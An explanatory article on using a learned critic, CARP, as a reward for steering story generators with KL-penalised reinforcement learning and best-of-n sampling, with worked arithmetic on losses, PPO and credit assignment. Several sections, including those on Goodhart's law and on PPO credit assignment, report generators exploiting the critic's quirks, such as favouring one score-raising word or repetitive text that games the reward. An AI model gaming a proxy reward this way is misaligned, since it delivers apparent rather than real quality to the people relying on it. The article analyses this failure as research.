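# Learned preference scores as rewards for text generation, and the risk of over-optimising them

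## Steering a language model with a score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Such a model, here called the generator, can continue a story plausibly without giving the reader what they wanted, such as a sadder story, richer visual imagery or a kinder protagonist. That wish, put in words, is the stated preference. One way to meet it is to train a second model, the critic, to score how well a passage fits the preference, and to use the scores to favour some texts over others. The reward is the number that training or selection is meant to maximise.

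The approach belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Its persistent problem is that the scorer is also a trained model and makes errors. If the steering is strong enough, the language model can produce text that scores well because of those errors.

### What a critic adds

A generator works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the generator gives "lantern" a probability of 0.2 after "She lifted the", and "slowly" a probability of 0.1 after "She lifted the lantern", the continuation "lantern slowly" has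 a probability of 0.02. Steering a generator means shifting these probabilities or choosing among the texts it produces.

The easiest way to steer a language model is to state the preference in the prompt. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) observed that prompting large models such as GPT-3 met some preferences consistently, but results varied widely for others, such as a protagonist's moral character. They were describing models from 2020 to 2022, so this may not hold for current ones. They also considered methods in which a second model directly adjusts the generator's next-token probabilities, but objected that these need a labelled dataset for each attribute.

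Steering a model this way also requires human labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, steered a version of GPT-2 towards "vividly descriptive" story continuations. They showed people an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations, asked for the best one, and trained a critic on 5,000 such choices. After an excerpt in which a character looks behind her for pursuers, the unsteered model wrote "There were no signs of anyone." One continuation from the steered model began "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." Judges preferred the steered model's text for 86% of excerpts. Five thousand choices is a modest number, but they covered only one style, and the team had to collect a new set for "positive and happy" continuations.

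A critic that takes both a passage and a stated preference as input would need only a new sentence for each new preference, not new labels. *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes one such critic, CARP, which was trained on story passages paired with human critiques.

Such a critic compares two texts by way of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and training places the lists so that texts the model treats as related lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one regards them as arrows from a common origin. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

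- The stated preference "more visual imagery" has the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.
- A passage describing a harbour at dawn has (2, 1, 2), also of length 3. The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89.
- A passage of bare dialogue about rent has (2, −2, 1), again of length 3. The products add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

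Doubling every entry of the harbour passage's embedding would leave its score at 0.89, because the score depends on the embedding's direction and not its length. The score always lies between −1 and 1.

### Choosing among samples

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts independently from an unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. The worse output is kept only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. With four draws, the better output is kept about 94% of the time.

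Generating n texts and keeping the one with the highest score is crude but works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. However, the system has to generate n texts for every one it returns. Selection can also change the output only so far, because the unsteered model wrote every candidate, and the gain from further samples shrinks quickly.

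### Changing the generator

Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead. Lambert describes it in *Lecture 1* of his course on language-model training as learning by trial and error. The generator produces a batch of continuations, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring continuations more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats with the updated generator. Ziegler and colleagues ran it for two million continuations, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Castricato and colleagues used the same algorithm with CARP's similarity score as the reward.

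Maximising only the reward is a bad idea, even with a flawless critic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal generator would always produce the single highest-scoring text, because putting any probability on a lower-scoring text reduces the average reward. An optimal story generator, for example, would tell the same excellent story every time.

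The usual correction charges the generator for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before steering. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the steered generator gives to text y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of the same text. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), over texts y drawn from π.

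The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping the models changes the value. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that one can estimate it by sampling texts from the steered generator, adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and subtracting the reference model's total from the steered model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in the descriptiveness task, where a continuation had 24 tokens. This is a quarter of a nat per token, so a typical token in the steered text would be about 1.3 times as probable under the steered model as under the reference model, and a typical 24-token continuation roughly 400 times as probable.

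The training objective is then to choose π so as to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β, a positive number that the experimenter sets, is the price of a nat. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, and it keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the critic's scores mean something. In their style tasks it also did part of the work of defining the task: they asked people to judge style alone, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

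This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). The proof is short. Take logarithms of the solution and substitute them into the definition of KL(π ‖ π*), and the objective turns out to equal β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the fact that a KL divergence is never negative is the only ingredient this result needs.

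Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating: the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets. On this reading, the penalty is part of the definition of the target, not only a safeguard. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible text, so the formula doesn't directly provide a usable generator, and training can only approach π*. In a test with an automatic reward, where they could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained model and the optimum after two million continuations. Further training largely closed it.

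### A worked example

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible continuations that are equally likely under the reference model, and the critic scores them at 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35. With β = 0.1, the factors exp(r/β) are exp(3.0) = 20.1, exp(3.2) = 24.5 and exp(3.5) = 33.1. Dividing each factor by their sum, 77.7, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the probabilities for β = 0.01 and, for comparison, best-of-8.

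| | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation scored 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Continuation scored 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Continuation scored 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Average reward | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.348 | 0.349 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

At β = 0.1 the critic's scores barely change the generator's probabilities, and at β = 0.01 they nearly determine the outcome. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to all three multiplies every factor equally and cancels out. The best and worst continuations differ in score by 0.05. Dividing this gap by β and exponentiating gives the ratio of their factors, which is 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.01.

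The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the reward. A cosine score cannot exceed 1, so a text can beat one scoring 0.35 by at most 0.65. At β = 0.1, this advantage multiplies its relative probability by at most about 665, which is too little to help much if the text is a million times less likely under the reference model. At β = 0.01, an advantage of 0.14 is enough to offset that difference. The penalty discourages strange text but does not rule it out, and such text can become likely if β is low enough and the critic scores it highly.

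Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its three probabilities, and therefore its KL divergence, would be the same if the scores were 0.30, 0.31 and 0.99. The two methods are still related. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the generator and in the limit of long outputs, best-of-n with a suitable n behaves like the optimal solution of the KL-constrained problem.

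Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers often quote as the exact value. For the example above, the formula gives 1.20 nats, while the true value is 0.93. It is close to exact when the generator has so many possible outputs that it hardly ever produces the same one twice, as with long passages. The divergence grows no faster than the logarithm of n. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples. In its summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

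The KL penalty is still the standard restraint when the reward comes from a learned critic. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. However, he lists several 2026 training recipes for models that use tools over many steps, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop the penalty. He connects its shrinking role with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, which are much harder to over-optimise. No program can verify that a protagonist is good-hearted, so this trend gives little reason to drop the penalty when steering fiction.

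### The score and the quality people want

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is accurate. In the worked example, the third continuation scores 0.03 higher than the second. It may have better imagery, or it may only contain a word that the critic learned to associate with praise for imagery. In either case, the formula gives it 95% of the probability at β = 0.01.

The critic's score is therefore a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want. To test how good a proxy it is, an experimenter needs a gold score, which is a second measure that was not used in the steering. Human raters can provide one, but they are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large critic as the gold standard and trained smaller critics to imitate its judgements. Because the large critic is also a proxy, this method can measure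 how far the smaller critics depart from it, but not how far it departs from human taste.

The general warning is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1984 work on monetary policy about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control, and the familiar wording comes from a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

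For critics, the law describes over-optimisation, which means pushing the proxy reward so far that the gold score stops rising or starts to fall. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised generator can earn high proxy rewards even on new prompts, so testing it on them with the same critic will not reveal the problem. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score first rose with the proxy, then fell while the proxy kept rising.

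## Training a critic to match passages with critiques

CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing) is a critic trained to match passages of fiction with the comments that readers wrote about them. Its training data contains no ratings or rankings. The critic can also score a passage by how well it matches a sentence that no reader wrote about it, such as "this is really exciting".

### The data

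Matiana and colleagues built the Story-Critique Dataset from over 80,000 stories. It contains 1,378,696 passage-critique pairs, or roughly 17 per story. The critiques are in-line comments on particular passages.

Reviewers tend to quote the passage they are commenting on and mention characters by name, so the critic could match critiques to passages without learning anything about fiction. For example, if only one passage in a batch has a character called Marguerite, a critique that mentions her almost certainly belongs to it. The team therefore replaced quotations with a placeholder token and masked the names.

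There is good evidence that this precaution was necessary. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added meaningless identifiers to images and their captions, so that a model could pair them by identifier alone. They trained one image-caption model from scratch and fine-tuned another already trained on ordinary data. Both came to rely mainly on the identifiers and neglected much of what the captions described. Two remedies helped, but with either one the models still performed worse than models trained on clean data. Masking is better because it removes a shortcut from the data itself, but it only works for shortcuts that somebody has noticed.

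### Two encoders

CARP takes its design from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but uses passages in place of images and critiques in place of captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried training a model to predict an image's caption word by word. This was slow to learn because many different captions could accompany the same image. They switched to the easier task of matching whole captions with images, which made learning about four times as efficient as with a simplified version of the prediction task. They trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs.

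The critic uses two encoders, one for passages and one for critiques. Both are versions of RoBERTa, a language model that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right. A final layer turns each encoder's output into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

The encoders process passages and critiques separately, which reduces the compute needed for scoring. Comparing 1,000 passages with 20 preferences takes 1,020 encoder runs and 20,000 quick multiplications of embeddings, whereas a model that processes both texts together would need 20,000 full runs. The drawback is that each passage is embedded without any information about the preference, so its embedding has to contain everything relevant.

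### The loss

Each training step takes a batch of 2,048 pairs and computes the similarity of every passage to every critique. Only 2,048 of these 4,194,304 combinations are real pairs. The rest are negative examples, which the critic learns to give low scores.

Write N for the number of pairs in the batch and sᵢⱼ for the similarity of passage i to critique j, so that sᵢᵢ is the similarity of a real pair. The symmetric contrastive loss, in the form that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) give for CLIP in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

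L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sⱼᵢ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability that the critic gives to the right critique for passage i, among all the critiques in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right passage for critique i, among all the passages. The loss is zero if all these probabilities are 1, and it grows as they shrink. The number t sets how strongly small differences in score affect the probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the encoders. Researchers call t the learned temperature, although it is really the inverse of a temperature.

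Here is a batch of three invented pairs. The real pairs are on the diagonal.

| | "Lovely imagery" | "These two never get to the point" | "This is really exciting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour at dawn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dialogue about rent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chase over the rooftops | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose t = 10. In the row for the chase, the exponentials are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(1) = 2.7 and exp(3) = 20.1, which add up to 77.4. The right critique gets a probability of 20.1/77.4 = 0.26, so this row contributes −log 0.26 = 1.35. In the harbour row, the right critique gets a probability of 0.94, which contributes 0.07, and in the dialogue row it gets 0.84, which contributes 0.17. The average over the three rows is 0.53.

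The same calculation down the columns gives the right passages probabilities of 0.72, 0.91 and 0.58, with an average loss of 0.32. The total loss is the mean of 0.53 and 0.32, or 0.43. A critic that guessed at random would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

The two directions can give different matches. Every critique in the table is closest to its own passage, but the chase is closest to "lovely imagery", which a reader wrote about the harbour. In the row for the chase, training pushes the similarity of the real pair up in proportion to 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, where 0.26 is the pair's probability. It pushes the other two similarities down by the same total, split according to their probabilities: 0.705 for "lovely imagery" and 0.035 for the comment about dialogue. The wrong critique with the highest probability therefore gets the largest downward push.

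Without t, the critic could hardly learn, because a cosine only ranges from −1 to 1. If t were fixed at 1, even a critic that gave the right critique a similarity of 1 and all 2,047 wrong ones −1 would assign the right critique a probability of only 0.4%. Radford and colleagues started t at about 14 and capped it at 100, since larger values made CLIP's training unstable.

A larger batch makes the task harder and gives the critic more varied wrong answers to learn from, but it needs more memory. To use less memory, CARP's training processes each batch in chunks. *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (2021) describes a similar method that produces exactly the same update as processing the whole batch at once. CLIP used batches of 32,768, and Zhai and colleagues found little further benefit beyond about that size.

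### What the matching task teaches

Bayes' rule gives the scores that a perfect critic would learn. Suppose a reader wrote one of the N critiques about the passage in question, and the rest are random draws from the dataset. The probability that critique c is the right one is then proportional to

p(c | passage) / p(c),

which is how often readers write c about a passage like this one, divided by how often they write it about passages in general. The loss is as low as it can be when exp(t·s) is proportional to this ratio. For example, if readers make a certain comment about one passage in 1,000 overall, but about one in 50 of the passages that resemble this one, the ratio is 20. If readers write "nice work" about good and bad passages equally often, its ratio is 1 for every passage, and a perfect critic's score for "nice work" would reveal nothing about quality.

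The critic's score estimates how characteristic a comment is of a passage, not how good the passage is, and the training data contains no information about which passages are better. The 2026 survey *Generative Models* makes the same point about CLIP, whose training signal "relies solely on pairwise identity matching".

Each column of the matrix compares different passages on the same critique, but the correct match is the passage the critique was written about, even if another fits it better. Suppose a rooftop chase has better imagery than a harbour scene, but the chase's reviewer wrote about its excitement, while the harbour's reviewer praised its "lovely imagery". Training still treats the harbour as the only correct match for "lovely imagery" and lowers the chase's score for that critique. A critic could overcome this with enough data, because passages with good imagery will attract such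 praise more often than other passages do. Even then, it would have learned what makes readers mention imagery, and a single startling simile might do that more reliably than a page of careful description.

The chase in this example is a false negative, a combination that training treats as wrong even though the critique fits. Zhai and colleagues describe the assumption behind such negatives as "usually noisy and imperfect" for images and captions. The assumption is probably worse for fiction, because a remark about slow pacing suits many stories, while a caption of a red car and two boats is wrong for most other photographs. Castricato and colleagues, who worked with the same data a year later, reported that stories commonly fitted several kinds of critique.

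Work on other embedding models suggests that this does real damage. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), false negatives are especially likely in large batches and narrow domains, and CARP's training has both. *Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents* (2025) reports that using the rest of the batch as negatives made a specialised text model worse for this reason. As a remedy, *RzenEmbed* (2025) leaves a negative out of the loss if it is too similar to the right answer. Then, if the critiques of two passages both praised the imagery, neither would count as a wrong answer for the other's passage.

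Filtering alone may not be enough. In *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared several refinements of the contrastive loss under the same conditions, using models of images and text. The plain loss scored 65.1 on their benchmark. Two methods for filtering false negatives scored 64.3 and 65.0, and two that put more weight on the most similar negatives scored 63.9 and 64.8. They explain that a negative with high similarity is hard to tell from the right answer but may not actually be wrong. Only a method that combined filtering with deliberately chosen hard negatives and specially composed batches improved the score substantially, to 69.0.

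### Reading the validation figures

Matiana and colleagues trained CARP in three sizes. They tested each on 1,000 held-out pairs after 1,400 training steps, or roughly two passes through the data. The largest version had an accuracy of 0.176 and a loss of 4.51.

An accuracy of 0.176 means that the critic gave the real match the highest score 17.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 candidates. A loss of 4.51 means that the critic was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 91 equally likely candidates, since exp(4.51) is about 91. Random guessing among 1,000 would give a loss of log 1,000, or 6.91, so training had cut the effective number of candidates by a factor of 11.

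A loss of 4.51 is equivalent to choosing among 91 equally likely candidates, which would give an accuracy of only 1.1%. The critic can have the same loss and still be right 17.6% of the time because its confidence varies from pair to pair, with some critiques easy to place and most nearly impossible. For example, if it gave the right answer a probability of one half in the cases it got right, it would have to give the right answer a typical probability of about 1 in 200 in the remaining cases to reach an overall loss of 4.51.

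This is partly due to the test. A careful human reader couldn't say which of 1,000 passages had prompted the comment "I think you can cut this". Li and colleagues make a related criticism of their own field's benchmarks, which count an equally valid answer as wrong if it differs from the labelled one. They had a language model sort the apparent errors into valid alternatives and real mistakes. The 82.4% of CARP's answers that were counted as wrong must also be a mixture of the two, but the accuracy figure doesn't show the proportions. The figures do show that the critic learned a lot about which comments go with which passages, but they can't show whether its scores agree with readers' judgements.

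### Scoring against a written preference

To score a passage for a stated preference, one gives the critic the preference in place of a critique. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot use, because the critic needs no examples of the new task. CLIP classifies images in the same way. Given a photograph of an animal, it compares the image with a sentence for each possible species and picks the closest sentence.

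Radford and colleagues found that putting "A photo of a" before each label raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone. This helped because the captions in the training data were mostly full sentences. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points. Matiana and colleagues similarly wrote each preference in four ways and averaged the results. One paraphrase of "this is really exciting" might be "I couldn't stop reading".

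One can average either the four scores or the four embeddings, and if all the embeddings have length 1, both methods rank the passages in the same order. The average of the four cosines is then the dot product of the passage's embedding and the average of the four preference embeddings. The cosine with that average embedding is the same dot product divided by the average embedding's length, which is the same for every passage. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrase's accidental associations, but it can't remove an association that all four phrases share.

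Using a preference as a critique can reward the opposite of what was wanted, because the critiques in the training data are reactions to existing passages. Readers write "Could use more visual imagery" about a passage with too little imagery, so a well-trained critic would probably give that critique a high score on bare prose. Someone who wants vivid prose should instead use what a satisfied reader would say, such as "the imagery here is beautiful". In the CARP paper, for example, the critique "Show, don't tell" was good at detecting whether a passage had enough action, although reviewers make that comment when something is missing.

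### The comparison with human readers

Matiana and colleagues also compared CARP directly with people. They had 200 participants judge seven stories against nine candidate reviews. The reviews were that the story drags, is boring, is too short, is too cheery, is really depressing, is really exciting, could use more visual imagery, has too open an ending, or has too abrupt an ending. For each story, the team converted the participants' judgements and the critic's scores into distributions over the nine reviews, then took the cosine between the two.

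For comparison, the team used three baselines built on GPT-J, a general language model with six billion parameters. The first prompted the model with two sample critiques, followed by the story and a candidate review. The second presented the nine reviews as a multiple-choice question. The third was a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to write critiques, using the Story-Critique Dataset itself.

CARP agreed with the participants better than any of the baselines, and its larger versions agreed better on average than its smaller ones. The largest version's cosine similarity reached 0.9 in some cases. None of the GPT-J models came close to the human judgements, and the one fine-tuned on the same critiques as CARP did worst. This suggests that CARP's advantage came from the matching task and not only from the data.

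The fine-tuned model's sample critiques help to explain its failure. All seven begin with the quotation placeholder, and four advise cutting something. In one story, a woman sets off for the beach in a sports car and climbs off a motorcycle when she arrives. The model commented that a line slowed the pace.

The cosine between two distributions can be high even when they have little in common, because their shares are never negative. Suppose the participants' shares for one story's nine reviews were 30%, 20%, three of 10% and four of 5%. A critic that gave every review an equal share would have a cosine of 0.81. CARP's cosine of 0.9 in the best cases therefore doesn't show how far it improved on a uniform guess. The team also measured the KL divergence, which more heavily penalises a critic that gives almost no weight to a review that many people chose.

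The bigger problem is that seven stories are too few to represent fiction, even though having 200 participants makes the human judgement of each story fairly precise. A critic that badly misjudged 35% of all stories would still have about a one in 20 chance of badly misjudging none in a random sample of seven. Seven stories are better suited to showing that one method beats another. If two methods were equally good, one of them would come out ahead on all seven stories by luck only about 1.6% of the time. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that CARP did better than three ways of using GPT-J, but weak evidence about how often its scores can be trusted.

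Other researchers were already using larger samples. *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, also published in 2021, tested its metrics on 150 human-written and 150 machine-generated stories, with five raters for each. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) later evaluated judges of creative writing on a test set of 2,480 story pairs.

The choice of stories and reviews further limits what the result shows. The paper prints seven passages of a few sentences each, which appear to be the test stories, and at least four contradict themselves. Besides the sports car that becomes a motorcycle, a goose enjoys a warm swim in a frozen pond. A human editor would probably mention these contradictions first, but none of the nine reviews is about consistency, so the comparison couldn't test whether the critic can detect them.

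A metric that has passed one test should still be used with care. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) observes that developers usually validate a metric on one specific task, and that later studies often find its scores correlate inconsistently with human judgement or not at all. GPT-J's failure, however, is weak evidence about newer language models. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) compared later models' ratings of stories with human ratings. They found moderate to weak correlations overall, but very high ones when comparing the average scores of different story generators. Such a judge is useful for deciding which of two generators is better, but steering is more demanding because it depends on the scores of individual passages.

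### Reviewers' habits, short passages and private data

Masking the quotations and names didn't stop the critic from picking up other habits of the reviewers. Matiana and colleagues describe several, and present them as convenient ways to use the model. Reviewers often put a smiley face next to a passage they liked, so a passage's similarity to a smiley face can be used to measure approval. They often began with an ellipsis or a quotation when pointing out a faulty sentence, so the quotation placeholder, which the team had introduced to remove a shortcut, can be used to detect wording and grammar errors.

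These associations accurately describe how the reviewers wrote, and they are useful as a quick measure of sentiment. They also show that the critic learned what counts as approval from a particular group of people commenting in a particular format. A smiley face may mean that a passage is excellent, or only that the reviewer found nothing seriously wrong with it.

CARP is also limited to short texts. Its training data consists of passages and local comments, so it wasn't trained to judge whether a plot twist is fair or whether an ending follows from the beginning. The CARP paper advises using the critique "Show, don't tell" sparingly because whether it applies often depends on the rest of the story. The paper suggests adding critiques of whole stories to the data and giving the model longer stretches of text. Castricato and colleagues listed the same limitation a year later and added that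 the critic can't be adjusted to the tastes of an individual editor or reader.

Finally, Castricato and colleagues say that licensing problems prevented them from releasing the Story-Critique Dataset, despite their efforts, and that they couldn't investigate the biases CARP had undoubtedly learned from it. The code is public in EleutherAI's *magiCARP* repository, so other researchers can train a critic of the same design on critiques they collect themselves. But without the original dataset, they can't check whose tastes CARP learned, or how often its training treated a good critique as a wrong answer.

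## Using the similarity score as a reward

Matiana and colleagues built CARP to judge existing stories. A year later, Castricato and colleagues used its similarity score to train a story generator. In their first experiments, the generator learned to exploit CARP for some preferences and learned nothing for others.

### The training loop

The generator was a version of GPT-2 with about 750 million parameters. The team first tuned it on ROCStories, a collection of 100,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events, so that it would reliably write stories at all. They held back 5% of the stories to use as prompts. Training then repeated this cycle:

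1. A program picks a held-back story at random and gives the generator its first five tokens.
2. The generator continues the story until it ends the text or reaches 60 tokens.
3. CARP computes the similarity between the continuation and the stated preference, which gives one score for the whole text.
4. The program compares each token's probability under the generator with its probability under the reference model, and charges for the difference.
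5. PPO adjusts the generator's parameters to make better-than-expected choices more probable.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 20,000 | Length of the run |
| Records per step | 64 | Scored continuations in each update |
| Layers trained | Last 2 of 36 | How much of the generator can change |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Size of each parameter change |
| Initial KL coefficient (β) | 0.2 | Starting price of a nat |
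| KL target | 50 | Divergence that the run aims for |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | How often PPO reuses the same texts |
| Clipping range (ε) | 0.2 | How far one batch can move a probability |
| γ and λ | 1 and 0.95 | How credit spreads back over earlier tokens |

The first three rows describe the general method. The others come from an example run for the preference "evil". That run used a later, repaired version of the critic, so the runs with the plain score may have differed. The example also gives a prompt length of 14 tokens instead of five.

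The run used 1.28 million records, if each step drew fresh ones. It took about an hour on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. This is little compute, but each preference needs its own run, which produces a separate version of the generator.

### How PPO changes the generator

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, each choice of a token is an action. PPO estimates the advantage of each choice, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

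Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several passes over each batch. This is risky, because the advantages describe the generator that wrote the texts, and the generator changes with every pass. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from any one batch. Write ρ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote the text, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average over all tokens of

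min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it.

For example, suppose the generator chose "lantern" with a probability of 0.20 and the choice has a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.16. If the probability has moved the wrong way, taking the minimum ensures that the objective counts the whole loss, so later passes can correct the mistake.

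Clipping improved PPO's scores considerably in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

Clipping does not limit how far the generator can move over a whole run. For example, a token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable. Only the KL penalty measures the generator's distance from the reference model.

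### One score for sixty tokens

CARP scores only the finished continuation, but PPO needs a reward for every token. The usual solution, which *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) found in existing open-source implementations, is to give the whole score to the last token. Every token also pays its own share of the KL penalty, so the reward for token t is

rₜ = −β × [ log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ) ], plus the critic's score if t is the last token.

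Here π(yₜ) and π_ref(yₜ) are the probabilities that the generator and the reference model assign to the token, given the text before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this arrangement as usual.

The problem of deciding which words earned the final score is known as credit assignment. PPO handles it with a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from an unfinished text. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the value function is often an extra output of the generator's own network. Write Vₜ for its estimate just before token t. The surprise at that token is

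δₜ = rₜ + γ × Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

and V is zero after the end of the text. The advantage of token t is then

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) × δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δₜ₊₂ + …, up to the last token.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives γ = 1 as the typical value for language models, which means later rewards count as much as immediate ones. With λ = 0.95, a surprise counts 5% less for each step back from where it occurred.

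Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty, that the value function initially predicts a score of 0.30 for a 60-token continuation that ends up scoring 0.42. The tenth token is "homeless", a word that CARP happens to associate with the stated preference. An untrained value function keeps predicting 0.30 until the end, while a trained one raises its prediction to 0.40 as soon as "homeless" appears.

| Token | Advantage, untrained value function | Advantage, trained value function |
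|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| 10 ("homeless") | 0.009 | 0.102 |
| 11 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 60 | 0.120 | 0.020 |

With the untrained value function, most of the credit goes to the last few tokens, which may be only a full stop. With the trained one, "homeless" gets the most credit. The words before it also get some, although they may not have affected the score.

Averaging over many texts removes much of this misplaced credit, but it works better for some features than for others. A word that raises the score wherever it appears soon stands out from the noise, whereas a well-built story depends on dozens of choices that each have only a small effect on the score and may never occur together again. Even if both raised the CARP score equally, the generator would probably learn to use the word first.

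*DPO Meets PPO* proposes rewarding each token separately as a remedy. One could try this with CARP by scoring the story after every token and rewarding the change in score. However, this would take up to 60 encoder runs per story instead of one, and CARP was trained on complete passages, so its scores for half-finished sentences may mean little.

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which used the same γ and λ to train a reasoning model, points out that the per-token KL penalty lowers the reward of longer responses. CARP's score has no built-in dependence on length, so a generator can get a higher total reward by reaching a high score early and stopping.

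### A loose restraint

The coefficient of 0.2 was only the starting value, though it looks strict for a score that can't exceed 1. The KL target of 50 suggests that the program adjusted β during training. Ziegler and colleagues adopted this technique because runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences. Their program raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when the divergence was below it, by at most 2% at a time.

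A target of 50 nats is loose. Over 60 tokens, it allows 0.83 nats per token, more than three times what Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their descriptiveness task. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used PPO to control style, with initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger divergences had tended to come with repetitive text that gamed the reward.

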